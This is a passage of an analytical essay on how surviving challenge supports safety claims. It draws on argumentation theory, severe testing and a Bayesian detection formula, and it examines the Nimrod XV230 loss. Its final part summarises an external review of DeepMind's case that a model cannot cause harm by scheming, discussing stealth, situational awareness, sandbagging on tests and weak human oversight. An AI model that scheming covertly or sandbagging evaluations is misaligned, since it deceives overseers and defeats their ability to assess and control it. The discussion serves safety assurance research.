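The two camps also disagree about when the maker of a claim may stop giving reasons. For Garssen and van Laar, the maker can stop at a premise that the assessor accepts or does not challenge. Siegel and Biro say that whether a premise needs more support does not depend on whether anyone has challenged it. Their example is the belief that the Netherlands lost the 2010 World Cup final to Spain. Somebody who watched the match, read about it afterwards and heard others discuss it has enough evidence to stop there, unless a good reason for doubt turns up. This evidence does not guarantee that the belief is true, but they think justification does not require a guarantee. Garssen and van Laar had already criticised an earlier example from Siegel and Biro, about a politician's lobbying, arguing that its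 stopping point is acceptable only if the other party accepts it or does not ask for more.

According to Garssen and van Laar, the maker in the pump review need not defend "nurses never override alarms" any further if the assessor doesn't object. Siegel and Biro disagree, and their view seems stronger for safety claims. The assessor may stay silent only because they share the maker's false idea of what a ward is like.

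Garssen and van Laar accept a form of argument only if the parties agree on it and it helps them criticise claims. Siegel and Biro reply that some criticisms are better than others. Suppose somebody claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. If it had the lowest population density of any European city, that would be a serious objection, but its many beautiful canals would be no objection. To tell these apart, we have to ask whether an objection gives us a reason to doubt the claim. Siegel and Biro conclude that criticism depends on the notion of support that critical rationalists wanted to do without.

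The parties to a safety review could adopt a stricter rule about starting points without settling this dispute. Garssen and van Laar mention that particular settings may limit starting points, for instance to observations or legally obtained evidence. A regulator could likewise reject any premise about staff behaviour that came without hospital data. Pragma-dialecticians could accept such a rule as a convention of safety reviews, and Siegel and Biro would probably welcome it for the reason they already give.

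### Correction over many discussions

Garssen and van Laar do not promise that agreement will lead to truth. Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, grants that a single agreement can be wrong, but tries to show that agreement generally does lead to truth when people keep testing their views under the rules and each discussion builds on earlier ones.

In his 2012 reply to Lumer, Botting argues that Biro and Siegel confuse a rule with one of its results. A discussion can follow the rules and end in an unjustified agreement, but this does not show that the rules are a poor guide to truth. A critic would need to show that people who use the rules repeatedly fail to get closer to the truth.

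He applies this to a group who all believe in the gambler's fallacy. Suppose they agree that after a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, it will land tails next nine times out of ten. After twenty such runs, they will expect about eighteen tails but will typically have seen about ten. They could doubt what they saw, say that the sample was unusual, or keep adjusting the rule, but each excuse becomes harder to defend with more tosses. Botting thinks they would eventually drop the rule, as long as they agree that what they observe should count as evidence.

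His logical point is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude about the rules from the election example. It is much less useful in the pump case, because a hospital wants to know about this pump's safety claim, and a procedure that works well over a hundred discussions may still have failed in this one. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the error. Coin tosses take seconds and everyone can see the result, whereas a nurse who overrides an alarm without causing harm has little reason to report it. If a patient dies, the staff may blame the illness. Even if they trace the death to the pump, the next review can correct the assumption only after the patient has died.

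Lumer adds that pragma-dialecticians don't make this claim themselves. Botting admits that it is "more implied than claimed" in their work. Garssen and van Laar go further, saying that their theory is about defending a standpoint against somebody with particular commitments rather than approaching the truth. Lumer also notes that Botting concedes that rules restricting the choice of premises might be better for finding the truth than rules that leave the choice to the parties.

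### What surviving the test is worth

Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, reopened the dispute by distinguishing senses of the word "argument", which can mean a set of premises with a conclusion, the act of putting them forward, or an exchange between people. Siegel suggested that apparently rival theories might be complementary, because each is largely right about some of these. But he gave priority to whether the premises support the conclusion, and objected that pragma-dialecticians call a standpoint reasonable or justified merely because the parties settled their dispute by the rules.

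Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, replied that this criticism misunderstands the theory. When parties resolve a difference of opinion by the rules, the standpoint has survived critical testing, but they have not justified it.

Garssen also explained that when both parties miss a mistake in the reasoning, they reach only a "quasi-resolution", which people almost always discover in hindsight or from outside the discussion. He treats a false starting point differently, because no theory of argument has criteria for "infallibly identifying true or justified beliefs", and the parties will often have to ask experts. So if the maker and the assessor had overlooked a logical error, Garssen would say that they had not really resolved their difference. Since they were only wrong about nurses, it seems that they did resolve it, although patients would be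 in the same danger in both cases.

The word "infallibly" makes the requirement too strict. Siegel and Biro have said that justification does not need certainty, so pointing out that nobody can identify true beliefs without error does not answer them. An assessor can often tell that a premise has no evidence to support it.

In his 2024 reply, Siegel asks why anyone should care whether a standpoint survives criticism. If survival gives no reason to believe that the pump is safe, an assessor could agree that the claim had passed every test and still see no reason to accept it. Yet the rules of critical discussion require the assessor to give up the doubt. Siegel also argues that critical rationalism undermines criticism itself. If there are no good reasons for believing anything, there are none for rejecting anything either, so even a devastating objection would give the maker no reason to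 withdraw the claim.

A follower of Popper could say that refutation needs only logic, because anyone who accepts that a nurse overrode an alarm last night cannot consistently accept that nurses never override alarms. The two statements do conflict, but giving up either one would resolve the conflict. An assessor who trusts the ward's records over the maker's assumption does so because the records seem better evidence.

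Popper faced a similar objection. Siegel and Biro (2008), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, and Critical Rationalism*, recall that Imre Lakatos accused him of letting in a "whiff of inductivism", inductivism being the idea that past success gives some support to a theory. Popper conceded that there might be a whiff of it in his assumption that science can get closer to the truth. Garssen and van Laar avoid the charge by saying that critical discussion, unlike Popper's science, does not aim at true theories. This makes their position more consistent, but less useful to somebody deciding whether to connect a patient to the pump.

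Botting describes acceptance as a practical attitude, so a person can accept a claim and reason from it without believing that it is true or probable. This describes licensing quite well, since a regulator can let a pump go on sale without being convinced that it is safe. But a sensible regulator would also want to know roughly how likely the pump is to kill somebody, and if surviving criticism has no bearing on that, the review has not helped with the decision.

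### Habermas and ideal agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas once linked agreement to truth much more closely than the pragma-dialecticians do. In a 1973 essay, he made agreement under ideal conditions the criterion of truth. Under these conditions, everyone can take part in the discussion on equal terms and question anything, and only the better argument sways people. Lumer objects that truth in this sense is empty, because we learn nothing from it about how the world is.

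Habermas later separated truth from ideal agreement. In the essays collected as *Truth and Justification*, first published in German in 1999, he held that people can justify a statement as well as possible, even under ideal conditions, and still be wrong. New evidence may change whether we are justified in believing a statement without changing whether it is true. He kept the tie to ideal agreement for moral norms, which he did not think described an independent world. How a pump behaves on a ward is a matter of fact, so on his later view agreement alone could not settle it.

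His early view still gives a good reason to criticize the pump review, because the people who would use the pump were missing. A single nurse could have told the others about overridden alarms. But an assessor could not use the early view to certify a claim, because real reviews are never ideal. Even if every nurse in the country had taken part, they might have missed a software fault that none of them had encountered.

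### A guess and a survey

How the maker and the assessor reached their assumption also matters. They might have guessed, without asking a nurse or looking at any records. Or the maker might have collected records from forty hospitals chosen at random and found no overridden alarms, and the assessor might have checked those records. If nurses override alarms in one hospital in ten, the chance that forty random hospitals include none of these is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. In that unlikely case, both sides would have good evidence for a false assumption.

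| Standard | Both sides guessed | Both sides relied on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| True premises (Hamblin's alethic standard) | The argument fails | The argument fails, but the survey gave nobody a way to tell |
| Justified belief (Siegel and Biro, Lumer) | The agreement is unjustified, because nobody had evidence about nurses | The belief is well supported, though perhaps not strongly enough for "never" |
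| Critical discussion (Garssen and van Laar) | The discussion was in order, and anyone may challenge the assumption in a new one | The same |
| Repeated discussion (Botting) | The rules are not at fault if later discussions take account of what happens on wards | The same |
| Ideal agreement (the early Habermas) | Nurses should have taken part | Nurses from the hospitals that the survey missed should have taken part |

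Siegel and Biro clearly have the stronger case when both sides guessed. They have much less to criticise in the case of the survey, and they accept this limit. They say that even a good argument can't be expected to show that its conclusion is true, because people are sometimes justified in believing a falsehood.

Critics could still object to the claim that nurses never override alarms. If nurses did so in only one hospital in fifty, a survey of forty hospitals would include none of those hospitals about 45 per cent of the time. The records are therefore good evidence that the practice is uncommon but poor evidence that it never happens, and an assessor should care about that difference where an overdose could kill.

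### Where the two camps agree

Both camps think that people are fallible and that criticism helps them find mistakes. Garssen and van Laar say that critical discussion can help people who want to know whether a standpoint is acceptable in itself, although pragma-dialecticians define its goal differently. Lumer thinks that rational people enter discussions partly to make their beliefs more certain by exposing them to a critical judge. Siegel and Biro have suggested that the theories may answer different questions, one about how to conduct a discussion and the other about how to evaluate an argument. Garssen and van Laar do not regard the theories as competitors either.

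Neither camp would accept that a review justifies believing the safety claim just because it followed the rules. Garssen denies that passing the test justifies a standpoint. The critics of pragma-dialectics take a view more favourable to the maker, because they think that good evidence, tested by good objections, can justify belief. To meet that standard, the maker would need evidence about how nurses respond to alarms, as well as a record that the assessor was satisfied.

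## How much surviving a challenge should raise confidence

In the alarm review, the assessor asked hard questions about whether the alarm sounds and none about whether nurses obey it. Those questions would probably have exposed a faulty alarm, but they could not have shown that nurses were overriding it. The maker's good answers are therefore evidence that the alarm sounds but not that nurses obey it, although the assessor accepted both premises.

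Surviving criticism supports a claim to the extent that the criticism would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. John Stuart Mill came close to this principle in 1859.

### An open invitation

In *On Liberty*, Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, and assuming it is true in order to stop anyone from trying. He thought only the first entitles a fallible person to act on the opinion. Our best-supported beliefs, he wrote, have no protection except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody accepts the invitation, or somebody does and fails, we are "far enough from certainty still", but we have done as well as human reason allows.

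A safety claim should remain open to challenge after it is accepted. If a regulator licensed a pump and then let the maker suppress reports from hospital wards, it would lose part of its reason for relying on the claim that the pump is safe.

Mill gives the same weight to an unanswered invitation to disprove a claim and a failed attempt to disprove it, but they can be very different as evidence. A maker could invite everyone to find fault with its pump, keep the software secret, and hear nothing. Mill did see that critics might be too much alike. He wrote that by "the world" each person means the part of it they come into contact with, such as their party, church or class. People who distrust their own judgement rely on agreement within that circle, and it never troubles them that they belong to it by accident. A review panel whose members all trained as software engineers has the same problem.

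### The people who object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* summarises the philosopher David Annis's view as follows: a person is justified in believing something only if they can meet certain objections that express real doubts, and it matters who raises them. Annis (1978), in *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification*, gives the example of Jones, who has no medical training. If someone wants to know whether Jones is aware that a virus causes polio, it is enough that he remembers a newspaper reporting that Salk said so. If Jones were being examined for a medical degree, we would expect a lot more.

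A nurse might accept a licence as enough to show that a pump is safe, but the assessor who decides on the licence needs better evidence. Requiring the maker to answer only real doubts is also useful, because no review could end if the maker had to answer every objection that anyone could invent.

Annis argued against philosophers who think justification depends only on facts about the believer, and not on other people. But if justification depends on other people's doubts, a claim can be justified too easily when those people are ignorant. Assessors can hold the right post and still be unable to detect a problem on the wards. If every qualified assessor believed that nurses never override alarms, none of them would have a real doubt, and the maker would have nothing to answer. Siegel and Biro found the same weakness in pragma-dialectics.

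### What silence shows

People also draw conclusions from not having heard an objection. Someone who reads on an unfamiliar website that a famous bridge collapsed last month may reasonably doubt it because they would expect to have heard the news already. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg named an essay after this reasoning, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). According to Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant*, Goldberg thinks the reasoning is good only if there is *coverage*, meaning that some group can quickly discover and report such facts, and its reports reach the person who relies on them.

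A hospital might reason that its pumps must be safe because it has heard of no overdoses. This works only if staff elsewhere would recognise an overdose as the pump's fault and report it, and the report would reach the hospital. If the chances of these steps were 50, 50 and 80 per cent, the hospital would hear about a deadly fault only 20 per cent of the time. For a pump that went on sale last week, the chance is close to zero, because there has been little time for an overdose to happen.

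Levy admits that coverage does not extend to obscure matters. If volcanologists changed their minds about the date of a Bronze Age eruption, most people would not hear of it, so not having heard of a change is no evidence that the date still stands. Most people would probably not hear of a fault in one model of infusion pump either.

Levy replies to Hrishikesh Joshi, who had extended an argument by Ava Thomas Wright. Joshi holds that the public can trust experts only if experts respond even to poor objections, since lay people can't tell which objections are poor. Levy answers that lay people can't tell good responses from bad ones either. A patient who read the full record of the pump review might not know whether the maker's answer about the valve was adequate. He argues that what matters is whether experts *would* have dealt with a good objection, even if nobody sees them do it.

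Levy acknowledges a drawback to this. Someone who wrongly dismisses a good objection to bad science may have the same reasons available as someone who rightly dismisses a bad objection to good science. His argument still suggests that publishing a review does less to justify the public's trust than it might seem, though publication could help by letting other experts check the answers.

### Severe tests

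Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gives the most exact version of the principle. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if and only if it were flawed. She calls this probability the *severity* of the test. The "only if" matters because a test that finds fault with everything is also useless.

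Mayo (2022) illustrates the lack of severity with clinical trials at Duke University in which more than a hundred cancer patients were promised treatment tailored to their tumours. The researchers had a model for predicting how patients would respond to chemotherapy, and they checked it against data they were supposed to have held back. A student raised the concern that they had removed more than half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted the model best. When researchers at another centre kept the data used to build the model apart from the data used to test it, the predictions were no better than chance. The original check had been almost certain to succeed whether or not the model worked.

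A safety review could fail in the same way if the maker chose which reviews to publish. Suppose the maker hires five reviewers, each with an even chance of catching a deadly fault, and publishes only a favourable report. If the pump has such a fault, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. The published report is therefore almost no evidence that the pump is safe, though the same report from a reviewer chosen in advance would have been some evidence.

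Statisticians disagree about how to treat selection of this kind. The Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses. Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing*, objects to using it to measure severity because it does not change when results are selected after the fact. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) defend a Bayesian approach but agree that an adequate account has to allow for severity. The disagreement need not matter in the example of the five reviewers, because a reader who knew about all five could take the evidence to be "at least one of five accepted" and would then give it almost no weight.

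Severity also depends on the wording of the claim. A survey of forty randomly chosen hospitals that found no overridden alarms would be a severe test of "alarms are overridden in fewer than one hospital in ten", but a much weaker test of "alarms are never overridden".

Mayo does not think severity should be turned into a probability that the claim is true. In *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), she points out that severity does not follow the rules of probability, because a poor test may give little support to either a claim or its denial. Her critics think this leaves out what people want from a test. In *Response to Howson and Laudan* (2020), she quotes the philosopher Colin Howson's view that "what everyone really wants to know" is how likely a hypothesis is to be false, given that it has been accepted.

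Discussions of this question often use the example of Isaac, a student who does very well on a test of college readiness in a town where only one student in a thousand is ready. If every ready student and one unready student in twenty would score as well, only about 2 per cent of the town's high scorers are ready. Isaac has passed a fairly severe test, yet he seems unlikely to be ready. Mayo (2013), in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, replies that one in a thousand is the probability for a student picked at random from the town, and that it does not follow that Isaac himself has that probability of being ready.

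Dethier (2025) reviews the exchange and concludes that Howson misunderstood classical statistics and that Peter Achinstein's later version of the argument depends on largely undefended assumptions about "what we care about". Dethier also doubts that Mayo's arguments would convince anyone not already inclined to agree with her.

The assumption about what we care about is easier to defend for a hospital, which does want to know how likely the pump is to kill somebody, given that reviewers accepted it. So the hospital needs a way to turn the quality of the review into a degree of belief. Mayo's reply about Isaac is still a useful warning, because the share of earlier pumps that turned out to be sound is not automatically the probability that this one is sound.

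### From detection to belief

A *fatal challenge* is an objection that would correctly lead reviewers to reject the safety claim if somebody raised and pursued it. The *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance that reviewers would raise and uphold a fatal challenge if the claim were false. For example, if reviewers would think of the objection 80 per cent of the time, and would then reject a weak answer to it 60 per cent of the time, *d* is 48 per cent.

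Suppose 900 of 1,000 safety claims are true and 100 are false. Reviewers accept every true claim and catch half of the false ones, so *d* is 0.5. They accept 950 claims, of which 900 are true. Someone who knows only that a claim passed this review should therefore be 94.7 per cent (900/950) confident that it is true.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that the claim is true. The chance that the claim is true and survives is *p*, since true claims always survive. The chance that it is false and survives is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Belief after acceptance is the first of these as a share of both:

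belief after acceptance = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If *d* is 0, the review could not have found anything, so the belief stays at *p*. If *d* is 1, acceptance makes the claim certain. The table gives the revised belief for values of *d* between 0 and 1 when *p* is 0.9.

| Detection probability | False claims that survive, out of 100 | Belief after acceptance | Chance that the accepted claim is false |
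|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 94.7% | 1 in 19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98.9% | 1 in 91 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 901 |
| 0.9991 | 0.09 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

The reviewers would have to miss fewer than one false claim in a thousand to bring the chance that the claim is false down to 1 in 10,000. That standard is very hard to meet by reading documents and asking questions.

The formula can also be written in terms of odds. Before the review, the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by 1/(1 − *d*), so a review with a detection probability of 0.9 raises them tenfold, to 90 to 1. The review contributes only this multiplier. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a measure that Irving Good and Alan Turing used in codebreaking during the Second World War, which compares the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with its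 probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is that the claim survived review, the ratio of these probabilities is 1/(1 − *d*).

### Adding challengers

One challenger who catches half of all flaws is not very reassuring, so a regulator might appoint five. If each false claim has one fatal flaw and the five work independently, the flaw gets past all of them with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. With *p* still at 0.9, the chance that the accepted claim is false falls to 0.35 per cent.

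Independence is a strong assumption, because people with similar training tend to miss similar things. A *shared blind spot* is a set of flaws that none of the challengers can see, however many challengers there are. Suppose 20 per cent of fatal flaws lie in a shared blind spot, perhaps because they arise only from what nurses do at night, and each challenger catches half of the rest. The five challengers then miss all of the flaws in the blind spot and about 3 per cent of the rest, or 22.5 per cent of all fatal flaws. The chance that the accepted claim is false is now 2.4 per cent, about seven times as high as before.

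| Number of similar challengers | Chance that the accepted claim is false, if they are independent | The same, with a 20% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 2.2% |

Adding similar challengers cannot bring the chance that the claim is false below about 2.2 per cent, because that chance remains even if they catch every flaw outside their shared blind spot. The regulator gains almost nothing by paying for more than five.

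A different kind of challenger can help much more. Suppose the sixth member of the panel is a night nurse who catches half of the flaws in the engineers' blind spot and none of the others. On her own, she would find only one fatal flaw in ten. But adding her to the five engineers lowers the chance that the claim is false to about 1.4 per cent, which a thousand more engineers could not do.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion about evidence in general. If a system has already passed many tests, passing another of the same kind is unsurprising and adds little confidence. They recommend seeking evidence that would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. For instance, they suggest following successful tests with static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it.

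The extreme case is a second reviewer who accepts a claim only because the first one did. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", as described in Alexandra (2014). If Bob believes something only because Andrew told him, and Charles has already heard it from Andrew, then hearing it from Bob gives Charles no further reason to believe it. Similarly, a regulator that licenses a pump only because another country's regulator did so adds an approval but no new evidence.

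### Where the numbers come from

The formula's main weakness is that hardly anyone knows *d*. Measuring it directly requires a collection of false safety claims and a record of how many the reviewers caught. Evidence on how often real reviewers find flaws is limited. The size of a blind spot is even harder to estimate, because it consists of things nobody on the panel has thought of.

Uncertainty about *d* should also lower confidence more than people might expect. Suppose a hospital thinks the detection probability is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5. The share of false claims that would survive is 1 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, so the hospital has to use the average, 25.5 per cent. The chance that the claim is false is then about 2.8 per cent, some 25 times the 0.11 per cent it would be if the detection probability were known to be 0.99.

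The prior, *p*, is just as troublesome, because the maker often has the most information about the pump and the strongest interest in a high figure. If the maker persuades everyone to start at 0.99, surviving a review with a detection probability of 0.5 raises their confidence to 99.5 per cent. If they start at 0.9, surviving a review with a detection probability of 0.9 raises it to only 98.9 per cent. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that high confidence in a claim may only reflect high confidence beforehand, so they want to know how much the evidence added.

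They still think engineers need prior confidence, however. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give about an even chance of getting through another *n*. If there are already good grounds for 95 per cent confidence that the software has no critical faults, the same test supports a forecast of about ten times as many failure-free hours. Much of the assurance in aircraft software therefore depends on the prior, which the developers have to justify with their own evidence, such as proofs that the program meets its specification, because a maker's general faith in its engineers is not enough.

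The formula also assumes that reviewers never reject a true claim, but real reviewers sometimes do. If they wrongly reject a fraction *r* of true claims, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *r*) in both places where it stands alone in the formula. With *p* and *d* at 0.9, rejecting one true claim in five lowers belief after acceptance only slightly, from 98.9 to 98.6 per cent. But if reviewers reject nine claims in ten whether they are true or false, acceptance does not change belief at all, even though the reviewers catch 90 per cent of false claims.

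Putting numbers on a safety argument can also give a false impression of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who altered the examples given in twelve proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods were also meant to judge whether the argument was sound, which they think should be done with logic. The formula for acceptance is much simpler, but its answer would be only as reliable as the guesses put into it.

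Even so, a rough value of *d* is worth having, because estimating it requires people to consider what the review would have found if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as an advantage of the measure from codebreaking, since assessors must take a contrary point of view to use it. They also suggest a verbal scale for experts who are uncomfortable with numbers, which includes "neutral" for 0.5, "surprised" for 0.1 and "very surprised" for 0.01.

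Before signing, an assessor could be required to rate on this scale how surprised they would be that the review found nothing if the pump had a fatal fault. "Neutral" corresponds to a detection probability of 0.5, "surprised" to 0.9 and "very surprised" to 0.99. The assessor in the alarm review could not honestly have claimed that they would be surprised if it missed a fault involving nurses overriding alarms, because none of the questions concerned nurses. Even "very surprised" leaves a 0.01 chance of missing a fault. That chance would have to be 0.0009 to bring the chance of a false claim down to 1 in 10,000, and people probably can't distinguish the two probabilities by how surprised they would feel.

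## What limits the people who challenge a safety case

To judge how likely a review is to miss a fatal fault, an assessor needs to know how reviews miss them. A review catches a fault only if evidence that would reveal it reaches a challenger, and the challenger examines that evidence before time runs out, recognises what it means, raises an objection, and rejects a weak answer. The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

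If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of detecting the fault is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Making one step certain would raise it only to 41 per cent. If one step cannot happen, the review will miss the fault however good the challengers are at the others.

The people who could have stopped the Nimrod safety case hardly read it. The outsiders who examined a Google DeepMind safety case read it closely, but they had no authority over it and little contact with the people who wrote it.

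### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried hot air. This conclusion appears in the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

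The aircraft's makers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the duct around 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew on it around 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The duct and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed. Mechanics looking for broken parts would have found none, so somebody had to think about how the parts could interact.

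The safety case was the opportunity to think about it. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. According to the Nimrod Review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team accepted BAE's work and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls the case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, which leaves out the ministry's work on the third phase.

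BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard 73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the crucial handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports, which broke the relevant regulations. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. It signed without reading the reports carefully or properly appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Afterwards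 the team classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable".

All three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But the manual lists three other Nimrods lost in earlier accidents, one to bird strikes, one to a stall, and one to a fire that followed electrical and mechanical failures.

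Each organisation also had failings of its own. BAE planned the work badly and rushed it. QinetiQ never made its role clear. The ministry's team worked in an organisation under orders to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of part of the Review, lists a programme begun in 2002 to cut manpower by 20 to 40 per cent. Haddon-Cave strongly criticised ten individuals: three from BAE, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ and two who had run defence logistics during the cuts.

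The Nimrod Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Hindsight can easily make a danger seem more visible than it was, but BAE had listed this hazard and marked it as unfinished. A reader who asked what remained to be done about each open hazard would have found it without unusual insight. Reviewers did almost none of this basic reading, so the probability that they would detect the problem was close to zero.

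### A safety case from Google DeepMind

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for AI models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that an AI system with such aims would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. They then used test results to argue that the model did not have both.

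In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that involves attaching defeaters to a case.

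The reviewers first had to define severe harm themselves, because DeepMind had not. They set the threshold at a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

They then looked for counter-examples to the first branch. DeepMind's researchers had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill at hiding what it does. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders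 within 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Neither incident took any skill at concealment, because the software had access to a privileged system and the ordinary checks failed.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, however, and DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm, so its researchers could restrict their premise to people who intend harm. That would not fully fix the premise, because a saboteur could make a change that looks like an honest mistake, and the CrowdStrike update suggests that a single change can be enough to cause a loss that large.

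The reviewers also checked DeepMind's evidence for the premise about oversight. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees.

For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the model lacked the two abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave these verdicts in words because numbers would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but could not make much direct use of the result.

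Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety claim, or a part it depends on, is not justified.

- The first attacks the use of the tests. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. A test also shows only what a model does on a task, whereas the safety claim was about what it is able to do.
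- The second attacks the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified what the oversight would consist of. AI systems also differ from employees, because they work faster, can share the same fault across many copies, and can produce more than people are able to check. The people checking may grow tired of alerts or trust the machine too much.
- The third attacks the reliance on testing the product alone. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also expect evidence about how an organisation develops and manages a system.

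Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had published it as research. DeepMind cites the case in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its later safety framework. Barrett's team applied the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as research, complaints such as the lack of a full hazard assessment matter much less. The CrowdStrike example matters equally either way, because it bears on whether the premise is true.

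These objections concern how well DeepMind supported its claim, which could still be true. Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to a failing specific to DeepMind. They also praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and the tests behind it.

### Expertise

The Nimrod safety case described the hot duct as in use only while the engines were starting, but the duct routinely supplied the extra air-conditioning unit throughout the flight. According to the military manual, anybody who operated the aircraft would have caught this mistake. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw up the case, and Haddon-Cave says that very few people there knew it existed.

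An aircraft engineer might be far better than a pilot at finding most faults and still have no chance of finding one that lies outside engineering. Suppose a panel catches 90 per cent of the fatal faults within its own field and 10 per cent of the rest, and that 30 per cent of fatal faults fall outside the field. It then catches 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent, of all fatal faults. The panel's members could easily believe that the figure was 90 per cent, because they would seldom hear about faults outside their field.

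The review of DeepMind's case provides a little direct evidence about expertise. Before the structured work began, all six reviewers read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the points that the team later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems straight away. Barrett and colleagues give no counts, and a group of six is too small to support a general rule. Still, if they are right, replacing one experienced reader with a beginner could reduce what a panel finds by much more than one reader's share. Some members of the team were new to safety cases, and the group spent part of its time learning the method.

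Challenging an argument about a system also takes different skills from understanding the system. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who listed an "imbalance of skills" among seven traps for writers of safety cases. An organisation needs one person who can develop the case and another who can challenge its assumptions, and Kelly thought the second was too often missing. A proponent who knows the system better and has had longer to prepare may be able to deflect a correct objection, which lowers the chance of the last step.

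### Access to evidence

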